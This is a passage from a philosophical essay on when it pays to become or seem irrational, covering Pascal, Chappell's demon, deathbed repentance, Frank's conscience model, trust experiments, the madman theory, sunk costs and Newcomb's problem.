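The best-known advice on changing one's beliefs comes from Blaise Pascal, who argues in the *Pensées* that it is in our interest to bet on God's existence. His imagined unbeliever accepts the argument but says he is "so made that I cannot believe". Pascal tells him to weaken his passions rather than look for more proofs, and to copy people who once had the same problem by taking holy water, having masses said and acting as if he believed. Doing this, Pascal says, will naturally make him believe and "deaden your acuteness". When the unbeliever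 replies that this is what he is afraid of, Pascal asks what he has to lose.

Like Kavka, Pascal thinks people can't believe something merely because believing it would benefit them. But he thinks they can choose to go to mass every Sunday, and that this may change what they believe. *Belief in a Fallen World* supports him. It holds that regulating one's beliefs may take intricate and sustained effort, but that such effort seems to be within our control. Pascal's unbeliever also has years to make that effort.

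Finally, an agent can try to forget why it wanted to change. A sinner could forget his plan to repent this way, but then he may never repent, so he needs an external reminder. He might pay a persuasive priest to visit him on his eightieth birthday, and then forget the arrangement.

### Which changes a penaliser accepts

Chappell's demon looks only at the woman's brain on Friday, so he will accept any change that makes her irrational enough by then. The billionaire's scanner also detects only the man's present state, but the contract also restricts how he can acquire the required intention. It doesn't count if he got it through hypnosis, by hiring a hitman or by losing his memory.

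A penaliser who judges why an agent changed may reach a different verdict from one who judges how. Suppose a woman who has never heard of the demon takes his pill for her migraines. A penaliser who rejects any change made by drugs would punish her, but one who objects only to people trying to escape him would spare her. The nephew is the opposite case, because he became fond of his aunt without drugs, by visiting her regularly, but did so to inherit her house.

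| Way of changing | Penaliser sees only the present state | Penaliser also rejects artificial means | Penaliser rejects any change made to escape him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or hypnosis | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Habit | Works, given time | Works, given time | Fails |
| New preferences | Works | Works if they develop naturally | Fails |
| New beliefs | Works | Works if they develop naturally | Fails |
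| Forgetting the plan | Works if something else prompts the change | Fails if the agent arranged to forget | Fails, unless he can see only present motives |

Everything in the last column fails for the same reason. The penaliser spares an agent only if she has changed and didn't change in order to be spared. If she changes in order to be spared, she meets the first condition but not the second. Adding steps doesn't help. If she takes one drug to give herself an innocent desire for another, she is still taking the first one in order to be spared.

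She might be safe if she also had another good enough reason to take the pill. If her migraines alone would have led her to take it, her wish to escape the penalty made no difference, and some penalisers might overlook that wish. But she couldn't escape by giving herself migraines for this purpose.

### Sin now, repent later

Mawson asks whether the selfish plan in Augustine's paradox would be prudent. He calls it Bartianism, after Bart Simpson, who proposes a life of sin and a deathbed repentance. An obvious risk is that the sinner dies too soon. Suppose a sin brings him a benefit of 50, the remorse he needs in order to repent costs him 20, and the punishment if he doesn't repent is 10,000. If q is the chance that he dies before repenting, the sin pays when

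50 > (1 − q) × 20 + q × 10,000,

so q must be below about 0.3%. A healthy twenty-year-old might accept that risk, but an eighty-year-old with a bad heart shouldn't. If hell is infinitely bad, even the smallest risk may be too great.

Mawson rejects Bartianism as a way of life because looking for profitable sins takes too much effort. He compares it to reading 10,000 spam emails to find one genuine business offer, when he could earn more by deleting them all and doing some extra teaching. But a profitable sin sometimes turns up without anyone looking for it. In his example, a man can barely afford his building work, and his builder offers to do it more cheaply for cash to evade tax. Whether it is prudent to accept depends on what it takes to repent.

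According to Mawson, God can't pardon people for regret that comes only from fear of punishment. He imagines a sinner who regrets his sins because he is about to suffer for them, and God pardons him. The sinner now has nothing to fear and is rather pleased with how his life turned out, so God withdraws the pardon. The sinner is immediately sorry again, and the cycle repeats forever. To avoid this, God has to require remorse, which is regret for the sin because it was wrong.

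Goetz's frightened man never planned to repent, but if he feels only fear, Mawson's God wouldn't pardon him either. His fear would have to turn into remorse in the few hours he has left.

Mawson therefore asks whether a sinner could arrange to feel remorse. He imagines a cheap pill that sharpens people's consciences and reminds them of everything they have done wrong. The sinner keeps one by his bed and swallows it when he is dying. A believer without such a pill could pray for God to make him feel the wrongness of his sins.

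The philosopher Stewart Goetz (not the Goetz of the paradox) objected that a pill taken for selfish reasons would be worthless to the sinner, because it only moves the selfish choice from repenting to taking the pill. Mawson replies that taking the pill and repenting are separate acts. Taking the pill is selfish, but it changes the sinner's mind, and he can then repent because he sees that he did wrong.

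Mawson is right if God asks only why the sinner is repenting now, but Stewart Goetz is right if God also asks why he took the pill. The sinner's remorse may be genuine in either case, so examining it can't settle their disagreement.

But there is a good argument for the more lenient God. A sinner whose conscience had really improved would also be ashamed of having kept a pill by his bed for this purpose. Mawson allows for this when he says the planner may have to repent of "gaming the system" too. Phil Goetz's God forgives a murderer who repents, so it is odd that he won't forgive a man who repents of having planned to repent. This argument doesn't help the woman facing the demon, because the demon isn't offering forgiveness.

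God could also defeat the plan without examining people's motives, by sending repentant sinners to Purgatory until they had suffered more than they gained by sinning. Mawson expects many Catholics to find this more plausible than a complete pardon, and many Protestants to find it less plausible. He cites the parable of the prodigal son in favour of a complete pardon, since the father runs to meet his son and doesn't punish him.

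Purgatory may also be unable to remove every profit from sin justly. Suppose two employees embezzle the same amount, and one invests it well while the other wastes it. They are equally guilty, so they seem to deserve equal punishment, but the same punishment might leave the investor better off overall. Mawson doesn't know whether remorse at the Last Judgment would hurt enough to make every such sin a mistake.

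### Whether people could repent after death

If sinners could repent after death, they could delay repenting even longer. *Knowing what you want* (Rooney 2024) uses ideas from Thomas Aquinas to explain why they might be unable to repent then. On Rooney's account, people reconsider what they want when their desires conflict or when they learn something new. A living drinker, for example, may want another drink and also want to stop wanting it. After death, a soul without a body would be aware of all its desires at once and couldn't be mistaken about them. Rooney thinks its desires would then become consistent, and the soul would identify with them completely.

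The soul also wouldn't learn anything that forced it to reconsider. Only seeing God directly could do that, and that would already be salvation. So the soul would keep wanting what it wanted at death. If this is right, God has a reason to care about a person's last moments, and the deadline isn't arbitrary. It is also bad for a sinner who dies before carrying out his plan. He wanted to repent, but only for selfish reasons, so his desires would probably settle around his selfishness.

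One might object that seeing their desires clearly for the first time could itself lead people to repent. Rooney is willing to allow one such opportunity to repent at the moment of death, which would suit Bart very well. But he adds that knowing what we want doesn't tell us whether it is good.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that a soul without conflicting desires has no reason to change. The father in Schelling's Case has no doubts about wanting to save his children, and he changes his state of mind because this will help him save them. On Rooney's account, the damned suffer because what they want doesn't satisfy them. If they dislike suffering, they seem to have a similar reason to want different desires. Rooney thinks they accepted the consequences when they chose what to care about, and that taking away their sinful desires would destroy their identity. That is plausible for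 someone with one overwhelming desire, but less so for an ordinary selfish person who would like to be comfortable.

He has a better defence in the toxin puzzle. Even if the damned have a reason to want different desires, having that reason isn't enough to give them those desires. They would need something like Mawson's pill or Pascal's years of practice, and perhaps neither is available after death.

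### How far back the penaliser looks

Whether the woman should take her pill on Thursday depends on whether the demon's test covers that decision. If it does, the pill will ruin her mind without saving her from torture.

If she doesn't know whether his test covers her decision to take the pill, she can compare the expected losses. Let b be the chance that it does, L the loss from torture, and c the loss from reasoning badly afterwards. Assuming he makes no mistakes, she should take the pill if (1 − b) × L is greater than c. If L is 100,000 and c is 50,000, she should take it only if b is below 50%.

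Somebody else might still be able to save her from the stricter demon. If her sister secretly put the pill in her tea, the woman wouldn't have decided anything. But she couldn't ask her sister to do it, or leave the pill next to the teapot as a hint.

The best evidence would be what happened to other people. The man in the toxin puzzle tries to find out whether earlier winners drank the toxin, and learns that he is the first to get the offer. The woman may be able to compare people who became irrational on purpose to escape the demon with people who became irrational by accident. She should take the pill if the demon spared both groups, but stay rational if he spared only the second group.

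## Whether people penalise visible calculation, and whether real change beats pretence

Outside thought experiments, employers and lovers also choose people partly by how they seem to think. Phil Goetz, who posed Augustine's paradox, argued in *Rationalists lose when others choose* (2009) that this puts rational people at a disadvantage. An employer would rather have someone biased in the firm's favour than someone who weighs everyone's interests accurately, and a lover likewise prefers a partner who is biased towards them. An official who grants security clearances prefers people who love their country emotionally, because someone who loves it for reasons might change his mind on learning one new fact.

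People can now partly hide how they decide. Goetz imagines a brain scan nobody can fool, which measures how much weight a person gives to other people's welfare. Once employers have it, rational people may find themselves "unemployable and unlovable". He expects the pressure to grow as agents become easier to read, through brain scans or by exchanging source code.

Several readers complained that Goetz was treating rational people as selfish. He replied that he only needs to compare two people who decide in the same way, except that one has an extra bias towards the employer. Suppose a worker can spend the afternoon on a task worth 10 to him and 2 to the firm, or on one worth 4 to him and 7 to the firm. A worker who counts both interests equally chooses the first, by 12 to 11. A worker who counts the firm's interests double chooses the second, by 18 to 14. The employer prefers the biased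 worker even though the unbiased one isn't selfish.

### Selfish aims or good reasoning?

The main reply to Goetz was that the biased worker may not be reasoning badly. If he really cares about the firm twice as much as about himself, the second task has the higher utility for him, and he is right to choose it. Being rational means pursuing one's aims well, whatever they are, so an employer who rejects people with the wrong aims isn't penalising rationality. One reader added that if he and his lover valued each other's happiness as much as their own, each would want the other to be more rational.

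Goetz was willing to say that the pressure selects utility functions instead of biases, since he thought that either way agents would become more like "subroutines" of the people who choose them. But the distinction matters a lot to someone deciding whether to become irrational. A worker who comes to care about the firm can keep all his reasoning skills and use them on its behalf, whereas the woman facing Chappell's demon has to lose hers.

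Finding out which explanation is right requires varying people's reasoning while keeping their aims the same. For example, parents could choose between two babysitters who are equally fond of the children, only one of whom thinks clearly in an emergency. If the parents object only to selfishness, they will choose the clear thinker. Choosing the other would support Goetz's point about reasoning itself. The babysitters need good aims because everyone would prefer a thief who reasons badly, even if they object only to selfishness.

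The security clearance is a harder case, since the official may worry about the applicant's reasoning even when the applicant's aims are good. A patriot who follows the evidence could reach a conclusion the official doesn't expect. One reader answered that if the official can see exactly how someone calculates, he can predict that person better than an emotional one. Goetz thought this was plainly false, because reflexes are easier to predict than calculations. He seems right in practice, since the official would also have to know every fact the applicant might learn.

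### A conscience that shows

The economist Robert Frank studied a similar problem in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987). In his model, people look for partners in ventures where a partner can profit by cheating and nobody can prove it. Some people have a conscience that stops them from cheating, and it shows imperfectly, for example in whether they blush. Cheats would take over the population if the conscience didn't show at all, and honest people would if it showed perfectly. Frank finds that both kinds can survive together when it shows partly.

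A simplified version with shopkeepers and assistants shows why. An honest assistant earns 2, while a dishonest one also steals from the till and gets 4 in total. A shopkeeper gains 2 by hiring an honest assistant and loses 2 by hiring a dishonest one. Anyone who isn't hired gets 0. Suppose 80% of honest people and 20% of dishonest people look honest.

If shopkeepers hire only people who look honest, an honest person can expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and a dishonest one 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so people do better with a conscience. With these wages, that holds as long as honest people look honest more than twice as often as dishonest people do. Gauthier's threshold for constrained maximisers was higher because they also risked being exploited, whereas here the shopkeeper bears that risk.

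Dishonest people survive because shopkeepers become less careful as honesty spreads. If 90 out of 100 applicants are honest, 18 honest people and 8 dishonest ones will look shifty. Shopkeepers then gain by hiring even the shifty-looking applicants, but if they hire everybody, dishonest people earn twice as much as honest ones and become more common. When the honest share has fallen to 80%, 16 honest and 16 dishonest people look shifty, and shopkeepers no longer gain by hiring from this group. The population settles there, with shopkeepers hiring two in seven of the shifty-looking applicants. Both kinds of applicant then earn about 1.7 on average.

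Now suppose acting lessons allow dishonest people to look honest half the time. They can then expect 0.5 × 4 = 2, against 1.6 for honest people, so they do better by faking a conscience than by having one. But dishonesty will keep spreading until fewer than 38% of applicants are honest. Even an honest-looking applicant is then more likely than not to steal, so shopkeepers stop hiring and the acting lessons no longer help.

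Frank's model supports a real change over a poor pretence, but the change is in what the agent wants, not in how well she reasons. An honest assistant could gain 4 in money by stealing, but if the guilt is as bad for her as losing 3, stealing is worth only 1 to her, and she does better to earn 2 honestly. She is a straightforward maximiser with a conscience. Macintosh's farmer escapes the penalty in the same way, by coming to want to help his neighbour.

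### Which preferences survive

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya ask more generally which preferences would spread if other people could see them. In their model, players act on what they want, but the preferences that spread are those that bring the most fitness, meaning success in passing on traits.

Suppose everyone in a population defects in a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player a fitness of 1/3 and mutual cooperation gives 2/3. A few newcomers arrive who defect against the others but cooperate when they recognise each other. If they make up 2% of the population, their average fitness is 0.98 × 1/3 + 0.02 × 2/3 = 0.34, slightly more than the defectors', so they spread. So when players can see each other's preferences, an outcome can last only if it is efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the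 population higher average fitness.

If preferences are hidden, the newcomers can't recognise each other and lose their advantage. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium in terms of fitness, so mutual defection can last. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya find that both results still hold in most cases when players can see preferences almost always or almost never.

So being visible can favour agents who don't simply pursue their own advantage, as Goetz thought. But every player in this model reasons well about how to get what they want, so none of them gains by reasoning badly.

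Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019) adds the possibility of lying. Agents can evolve greater sophistication, which is costly but sometimes lets them hide their preferences and intentions from less sophisticated opponents. Again, essentially only efficient outcomes are stable. Under some further assumptions, such an outcome is stable only if the gain from exploiting others is less than the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of sophistication adjusted for how often deception works.

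In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator raises fitness by 1/3, from 2/3 to 1. If sophistication reduces fitness by 0.1 and works in 20% of encounters, a deceiver gains only 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.07 on average, which is less than the loss. If it works half the time, the gain is about 0.17, and deceivers can invade. The model therefore can't settle whether real change beats pretence until someone measures how well people can deceive each other and how much doing so reduces their fitness.

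### Helping without checking the cost

Psychologists have studied one easily observed form of calculation, which is checking what sacrifice a good deed would require before doing it. Someone who would make almost any sacrifice to help has little need to check, while someone who helps only when the sacrifice is small has to. Not checking may therefore be a sign of good character.

The sign is reliable only if it is harder for untrustworthy people to give. In the model in *Cooperating to show that you care*, one person can make a sacrifice to help another, who then decides whether to trust the helper. Someone who plans to betray that trust gains more from it than someone who will repay it, so untrustworthy people have more reason to help. Helping can still distinguish trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones if trustworthy people mind the sacrifice less, for instance because they care about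 the person they are helping.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in two experiments. In one, people could choose whether to see the exact cost of cooperating. In the other, the researchers measured how long people spent considering it. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted those who cooperated this way more, and they were in fact more trustworthy.

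Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online studies, including this one, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. For this study they recruited 1,826 people, compared with 735 originally, and didn't find a significant effect. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. But Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one central finding from each paper, so the failure doesn't show that this paper's other findings are wrong.

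*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) is a larger study, with 13,073 participants in five experiments. In the first experiment, a potential helper learned that someone had cheated a victim out of 10p. The helper had 10p and could pay for the victim to receive 15p. The cost was between nothing and 10p, and the helper could check it before deciding. An observer then chose how much of another 10p to entrust to the helper. The experimenters tripled this money, and the helper decided what share to send back. In other experiments, people could punish the cheat instead of helping the victim, or they knew the cost and could check how much good or harm they would do.

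| What people could check | Checked when nobody could see | Checked when observers could see | Share of money observers sent to those who checked and acted | Share sent to those who acted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost of helping | 78% | 69% | 60.6% | 63.4% |
| Own cost of punishing | 67% | 54% | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| Benefit to the victim | 83% | 78% | 61.5% | 63.1% |

People checked the cost less when someone could see, so they expected observers to dislike it. But the observers hardly cared, and none of the differences in trust in the table is statistically significant. Among observers who understood the game best, helpers who didn't check the cost received 68.3% and those who did received 62.7%, which is just significant. A separate Bayesian analysis also favoured a difference among helpers, but it favoured one among punishers too, in the opposite direction to what Engeler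 and Raihani had predicted.

The reward for not checking was also small. Observers sent uncalculating helpers about 0.3p more, which became 0.85p after tripling. The helpers returned nearly half of what they received, so their better reputation earned them less than half a penny, a poor return for giving up the chance to avoid a cost of up to 10p.

Observers had some reason to care more than they did about whether helpers checked the cost. Helpers who didn't check returned 48.7% of the money, while those who checked returned 43.5%, a clearly significant difference. So an employer who prefers uncalculating people may be using a fairly good sign of how they will behave, and may not object to calculation itself.

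The experiment on the benefit to the victim comes closer to separating Goetz's explanation from the main reply. Checking how much good one will do takes as much deliberation as checking the cost to oneself, but it isn't selfish. If observers disliked deliberation as such, they should have trusted helpers who checked the benefit less. Observers sent these helpers only 1.6 percentage points less, which could easily be chance. This gives Goetz little support. But the gap for checking one's own cost was only 2.8 points, so the study also doesn't show that observers treat the two kinds of checking differently.

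Some people seem to have skipped checking the cost only because they were being watched. Among potential helpers, 31% decided without checking when observers could see, compared with 22% when nobody could. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 9 in every 31 people who skipped checking in public would have checked in private. These people really did decide without the information, but they made themselves look less calculating than they usually are. Observers couldn't tell them apart from people who never wanted to look.

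### Leaders with a reputation for madness

Some politicians have thought it useful to seem irrational. Richard Nixon promoted the "madman theory", which holds that a leader who seems unstable can coerce foreign adversaries more easily. McManus (2019) ran the first large statistical test of this theory in *Crazy Like a Fox?*. She used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness, and compared these with their involvement in militarised disputes. She later corrected an error in how she had coded military power, which changed some of the results (McManus, 2020).

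The corrected results count against the theory on deterrence. She analysed 62,384 cases, each pairing a possible attacker with a possible target for up to a year. On average, the chance that the attacker would start a dispute with the target was 0.7%. In her model, a slight reputation for madness raises a target's risk from 0.7% to about 1.1%, and a strong one raises it to about 6%.

Newspapers may call leaders mad because a conflict is already coming. McManus reduces this problem by using each leader's reputation from the previous year and controlling for their recent disputes. The result for strong reputations also holds when she averages reputations over ten years. A few unusual leaders may still strongly affect the estimates, since Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 most influential cases. But when she removes about 300 cases with the most extreme reputations, leaders with a reputation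 for madness are still targeted more often.

Once a leader has started a dispute, the question is whether the target backs down or responds with military action of its own. Targets responded in 42% of the 759 disputes she studied. The effect of the threatening leader's reputation depends on their country's share of the two sides' combined military power. If the chance of resistance would otherwise be 42%, her estimates imply roughly the following:

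| Threatening leader's reputation | Chance of resistance when their country has 20% of the power | Chance when it has 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Not mad | 42% | 42% |
| Slightly mad | 15% | 39% |
| Very mad | 38% | 68% |

A slight reputation for madness helps leaders whose countries have less than about 40% of the combined power. The estimates for very mad leaders are less reliable because these leaders started only about 14 of the disputes, and averaging reputations over five years removes their disadvantage.

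McManus thinks very mad leaders do badly because nobody trusts them to keep the peace. Suppose a country loses 20 if it gives in to a demand and 100 if it is attacked. If a sane leader would attack 30% of the time when refused and never otherwise, refusing has an expected loss of 30, so the country gives in. With a slightly mad leader, these chances might be 50% and 5%. The expected loss is then 50 for refusing and 25 for giving in, so the threat works even better. A very mad leader might attack 90% of the time when refused and 80% of the time anyway. The expected loss is now 100 for giving in and only 90 for refusing, so the country resists. In a talk on her more recent work, McManus (2025) likewise argues that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but makes it harder for them to credibly promise peace.

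This explains why madness works better for the father in Schelling's Case than for Nixon. The father isn't demanding anything, so he doesn't need the robber to trust him. He only needs to be someone it is useless to threaten. Parfit's example is therefore a poor guide for anyone who wants to use madness to make threats or deals.

The studies measure reputations, so they don't show whether madness works better when it is real. An earlier article based on the same research, LSE's *Trump’s foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, points out that leaders who are really mad will probably make strategic errors. This agrees with the earlier argument that an agent does better to seem irrational than to be irrational, provided others believe the pretence.

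Some evidence also suggests that reputedly mad leaders are less reckless than people think. When another country started a dispute with them, leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than others to respond with force. On the corrected estimates, a 42% chance of responding with force would fall to about 22%. But their enemies may have chosen moments when they were weak, and the estimate is no longer statistically significant in some additional tests.

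### Honouring sunk costs to look reliable

Useful irrationality can look ordinary. Someone who sits through a dull play because the ticket was expensive is honouring a sunk cost. Economists usually regard this as a mistake, since the money is gone either way. The philosopher Ryan Doody thinks honouring sunk costs can be a way to look like a good teammate.

Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, describes a game show with two boxes, one containing a skiing holiday and the other a beach holiday. A contestant knows which is which and slightly prefers the beach, so she adds a $50 voucher to that box. She then changes her mind, takes the skiing holiday and loses the voucher. People tend to find this irrational, even though she did what she thought best each time.

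In a second version, a die roll determines which box contains which holiday, and the contestant adds the voucher before learning the result. She bets on the more likely box, loses, and takes the holiday she wanted from the other one. This time people don't think she was irrational, although she also lost $50 that a different choice would have saved.

Doody explains the difference by what she could have hidden. In the first version, she could have taken the beach holiday and looked as if she had known what she wanted all along. In the second, everyone has seen her lose her bet. He suggests that people want to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves because they depend on cooperation. A good teammate doesn't have unstable preferences, which make people hard to predict, or lose bets, which can make them look rash.

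According to *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), honouring sunk costs can help keep such a story believable. Suppose the contestant would now pay $80 more for skiing than for the beach. Switching would lose her the $50 voucher but still leave her $30 better off. But if her friends would trust her less with joint plans after seeing her change her mind, and she would give up more than $30 to avoid that, she should go to the beach.

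This combines real change with pretence. The contestant pretends that her preferences are stable, but she may do so because she has acquired a real desire to seem consistent. Social life could have given her this desire without her planning it. She would then feel it even when nobody is watching, and honouring the sunk cost would satisfy it.

Doody's suggestion is plausible but needs testing. Experimenters could compare cases in which honouring a sunk cost would hide a mistake with cases in which everyone already knows about the mistake. If he is right, people should feel less pressure to honour the sunk cost when the mistake is already known. Experimenters could also test whether observers trust people who honour sunk costs more, since few people would put a manager in charge of a new project after she refused to abandon a hopeless one, even if she seemed steady.

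### Comparing real change with pretence

None of these studies compares people who have stopped calculating with people who only pretend to. An experiment could do this by adapting the helping game. Some helpers would be unable to see the cost of helping, while others could look at it secretly, with a known chance that the observer would find out. Observers would know that the game included both kinds of helper.

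The secret lookers would save money by refusing to help when it was expensive, but they would lose trust when someone caught them. If looking saved them 1p a round on average and being caught lost them 5p, they would be better off pretending as long as observers caught them less than 20% of the time. The experimenters would also have to measure how often people get caught when they hide their calculations face to face, since a chance of detection set by a computer is weak evidence about ordinary liars.

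A second part of the experiment would test Goetz's claim. The experimenters would pay every helper a share of whatever the observer earned, so that all helpers had the same reason to help the observer. They would give some helpers accurate information about the best choice and others misleading information, then let observers choose between them. If observers preferred the badly informed helpers, they would be penalising good decision-making itself. If they preferred the well-informed ones, that would support the view that people object to selfish aims.

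Such a study would have to be large because the amounts observers sent in Engeler and Raihani's experiments varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. An experiment in which each observer saw only one kind of helper would need about 2,700 observers in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

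## Whether being worse off shows that an agent was irrational

If employers prefer people who reason badly, good reasoners will end up poorer, and someone might conclude that they weren't reasoning well. Opponents of causal decision theory have made a version of this argument for decades, asking its followers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In Newcomb's problem, those followers take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000, while people who take only one box usually leave with $1 million.

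Gibbard and Harper (1978) answered in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that irrational people will get rich if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality. If a school gave prizes to the pupils it expected to fail arithmetic, most of the winners would be bad at arithmetic, and nobody would take the prizes as evidence that their sums were right.

David Lewis defended the same answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since she fills the box before anyone chooses and the choice doesn't cause the reward.

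### Whether one-boxers can accept this answer

Lewis considered whether one-boxers and two-boxers could agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. He concluded, with regret, that one-boxers can consistently deny it.

Suppose the predictor tells the agent, who believes her, that she will now leave the million only if she expects the agent to make whichever choice is irrational under EDT. If one-boxing were the irrational choice, it would be excellent evidence of a million, which would make it rational under EDT. The same would be true of two-boxing if it were the irrational choice. If the two choices were equally good, neither would be irrational, so the opaque box would always be empty. Two-boxing would then be $1,000 better, so the choices wouldn't be equally good. The predictor can't carry out this policy in any of these cases.

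Under EDT, expecting a choice to come with a large enough reward makes that choice rational, so an irrational choice can bring a rich reward only if the agent didn't expect it. Two-boxers can't claim to be surprised, since they knew what the predictor would do. Lewis called the result a standoff, because each side can consistently keep its own view of what the money shows.

His argument covers only rewards for choices. Suppose a scanner pays a million to anyone whose brain follows CDT, whatever they choose. A follower of EDT who knows how the scanner works and knows that he follows EDT can see that he won't get the million, and neither choice would be evidence that he will. He stays poor without choosing badly by his own standard. One-boxers therefore also have to accept that good reasoners sometimes end up poor, and deny only that this happens in Newcomb's problem.

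### Wealth held and wealth created

Dmitri Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between two game-show contestants. A computer program that is right 90% of the time has predicted their choices from brain scans. Erica took one box and won a million, while Chloe took both and won a thousand. When Erica asks why Chloe isn't rich, Chloe says the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her.

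Chloe then reminds Erica of an earlier round with transparent boxes. Both women saw that their left-hand box was empty, but another contestant, Fred, saw a million dollars in his and still didn't take the extra $1,000. Erica agrees that Fred made a mistake. But he won more than she did in that round, so if being richer shows that someone is more rational, Fred should have been more rational than Erica.

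Erica replies that it is fair to compare only people who face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred could see a million and Erica couldn't, so they faced different choices. Erica and Chloe faced the same choice in the final round, because neither could see into the opaque box. A follower of FDT, who thinks Fred was right to leave the $1,000, doesn't need this reply.

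Chloe points out that she could have been lucky and won $1,001,000. Erica therefore calculates that, over many games, one-boxing would win $900,000 on average and two-boxing would win $101,000. Chloe still thinks this is unfair, because the program would put the million in front of Erica far more often. Erica asks what connection Chloe does see between playing well and winning money, since the point of the game is to win money.

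Chloe first suggests judging a choice by how the other option would have done in the same rounds. In the rounds where she takes both boxes, taking one would have won her $1,000 less every time. But this test fails in a game with two doors, where the program puts $100 behind the door it expects the player not to open and is right 80% of the time. Someone who always opens the black door wins $20 on average and would have won $80 by opening the white one. The same is true in reverse for the white door, so by this test Chloe would have to call her choice irrational whichever door she opened.

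She then considers choosing a door at random in her head. This would win her $50 on average if the program couldn't predict her choice. But the program has scanned her brain and may be able to predict her choice, in which case she still averages $20. Chloe suggests judging players as if they were unpredictable, and Erica answers with a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the program expects the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The program is right 90% of the time. Under Chloe's suggestion, Erica should take X seven times out of eight, which wins only $11.25 on average. Erica takes Y every time and wins $20.

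Chloe finally decides that people's rationality should be judged by the wealth they create, not the wealth they end up with. A man who inherited a fortune may be richer than a good investor and still invest badly. To judge his investments, we have to compare what he has with what he would have had if he had invested differently. Chloe takes the average winnings from a choice and subtracts what the other option would have won on average in the same rounds. If the result is negative for both options, she picks the one closer to zero.

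| Choice | Average winnings | What the other option would have won in the same rounds | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

This gives Chloe the answers she wants about the boxes and the doors. But it also implies that she should take envelope X and win $10 on average, when she could be certain of $20. Erica calls this silly, and it is the least attractive part of Chloe's position. Chloe accepts it because someone who takes Y usually leaves $100 behind in X.

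Erica also suggests measuring how much each woman's fortune grew as a result of her choice, which would favour the one who won a million. Chloe replies with a version in which the program pays any million-dollar prize into the contestant's bank account the day before the game. Erica would still refuse the $1,000, so her fortune wouldn't grow on the day of the game, while Chloe's would grow by $1,000. It would be odd if the timing of the payment affected who had played well.

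Erica and Chloe don't end up agreeing. Erica thinks she deserves credit for the million because leaving the $1,000 behind is evidence that the million is there. Chloe gives people credit only for what their choices cause.

### Applying the measure to the demon

Chappell's demon is an easier test for Chloe's measure than the envelopes. Suppose the woman would lose 100,000 units of utility by being tortured and 50,000 by reasoning badly for the rest of her life. On Thursday, taking the pill leaves her 50,000 better off than refusing it, so her choice creates 50,000. By Saturday, the demon has gone, and she bets savings worth 5,000 to her on a dream. The bet can't affect whether he tortured her, so she is throwing away nearly 5,000. Chloe's measure therefore supports Parfit's verdicts about both acts.

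Erica's measure doesn't go wrong here either. If the woman has no pill, she may end up much worse off than a foolish neighbour whom the demon spares, but Erica doesn't have to say that he chose better. The woman knows that she reasons well, so she should expect torture. If the neighbour knows that he doesn't, he should expect to be spared. Erica wouldn't compare them, because they have different evidence. The demon case therefore doesn't help us decide between Erica and Chloe.

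### Can rationality be a curse?

Gauthier thought that something must be wrong with a theory of rationality if following it made people worse off. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) expects this to happen when people's choices depend on predictions of each other's choices. Suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian won't be there. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, she only has to estimate how likely that is. But if Brian wants to go only if Jane does, she has to predict his choice, which depends on his prediction of hers, and he has to do the same.

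In Gauthier's view, a straightforward maximiser does well when his circumstances don't depend on what kind of chooser he is, but does badly when other people base their choices on what they expect him to choose, as the farmer's neighbour does.

Gauthier later complained that, on the standard theory, being rational could be a curse. He admitted that his own theory doesn't avoid every such case, because someone might directly reward people for reasoning badly about what is true. He thought no theory could avoid that.

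Parfit replies that a theory could easily avoid the objection that rational agents can end up worse off, by counting any reasoning as good if it benefits the reasoner. But nobody should want such a theory. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only men called Bertie in pink bow ties can act rationally, the belief would benefit them but still be absurd. Parfit concludes that any good theory has to allow for rewards for irrationality, in action as well as in belief, so the self-interest theory is not at fault for doing so.

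This defeats the general complaint, but Gauthier can make a narrower one. He could say that rationality shouldn't be a curse when other people respond only to what someone will do. That would exclude the demon's case but include the farmer's neighbour, who doesn't care how the farmer reasons as long as he turns up to help. Parfit's comparison with absurd beliefs doesn't refute this narrower complaint, because the demon rewards a belief, while the neighbour responds to the help she expects. But Parfit can still say that her response shows only that it was useful for the farmer to be willing to help.

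### No procedure does best everywhere

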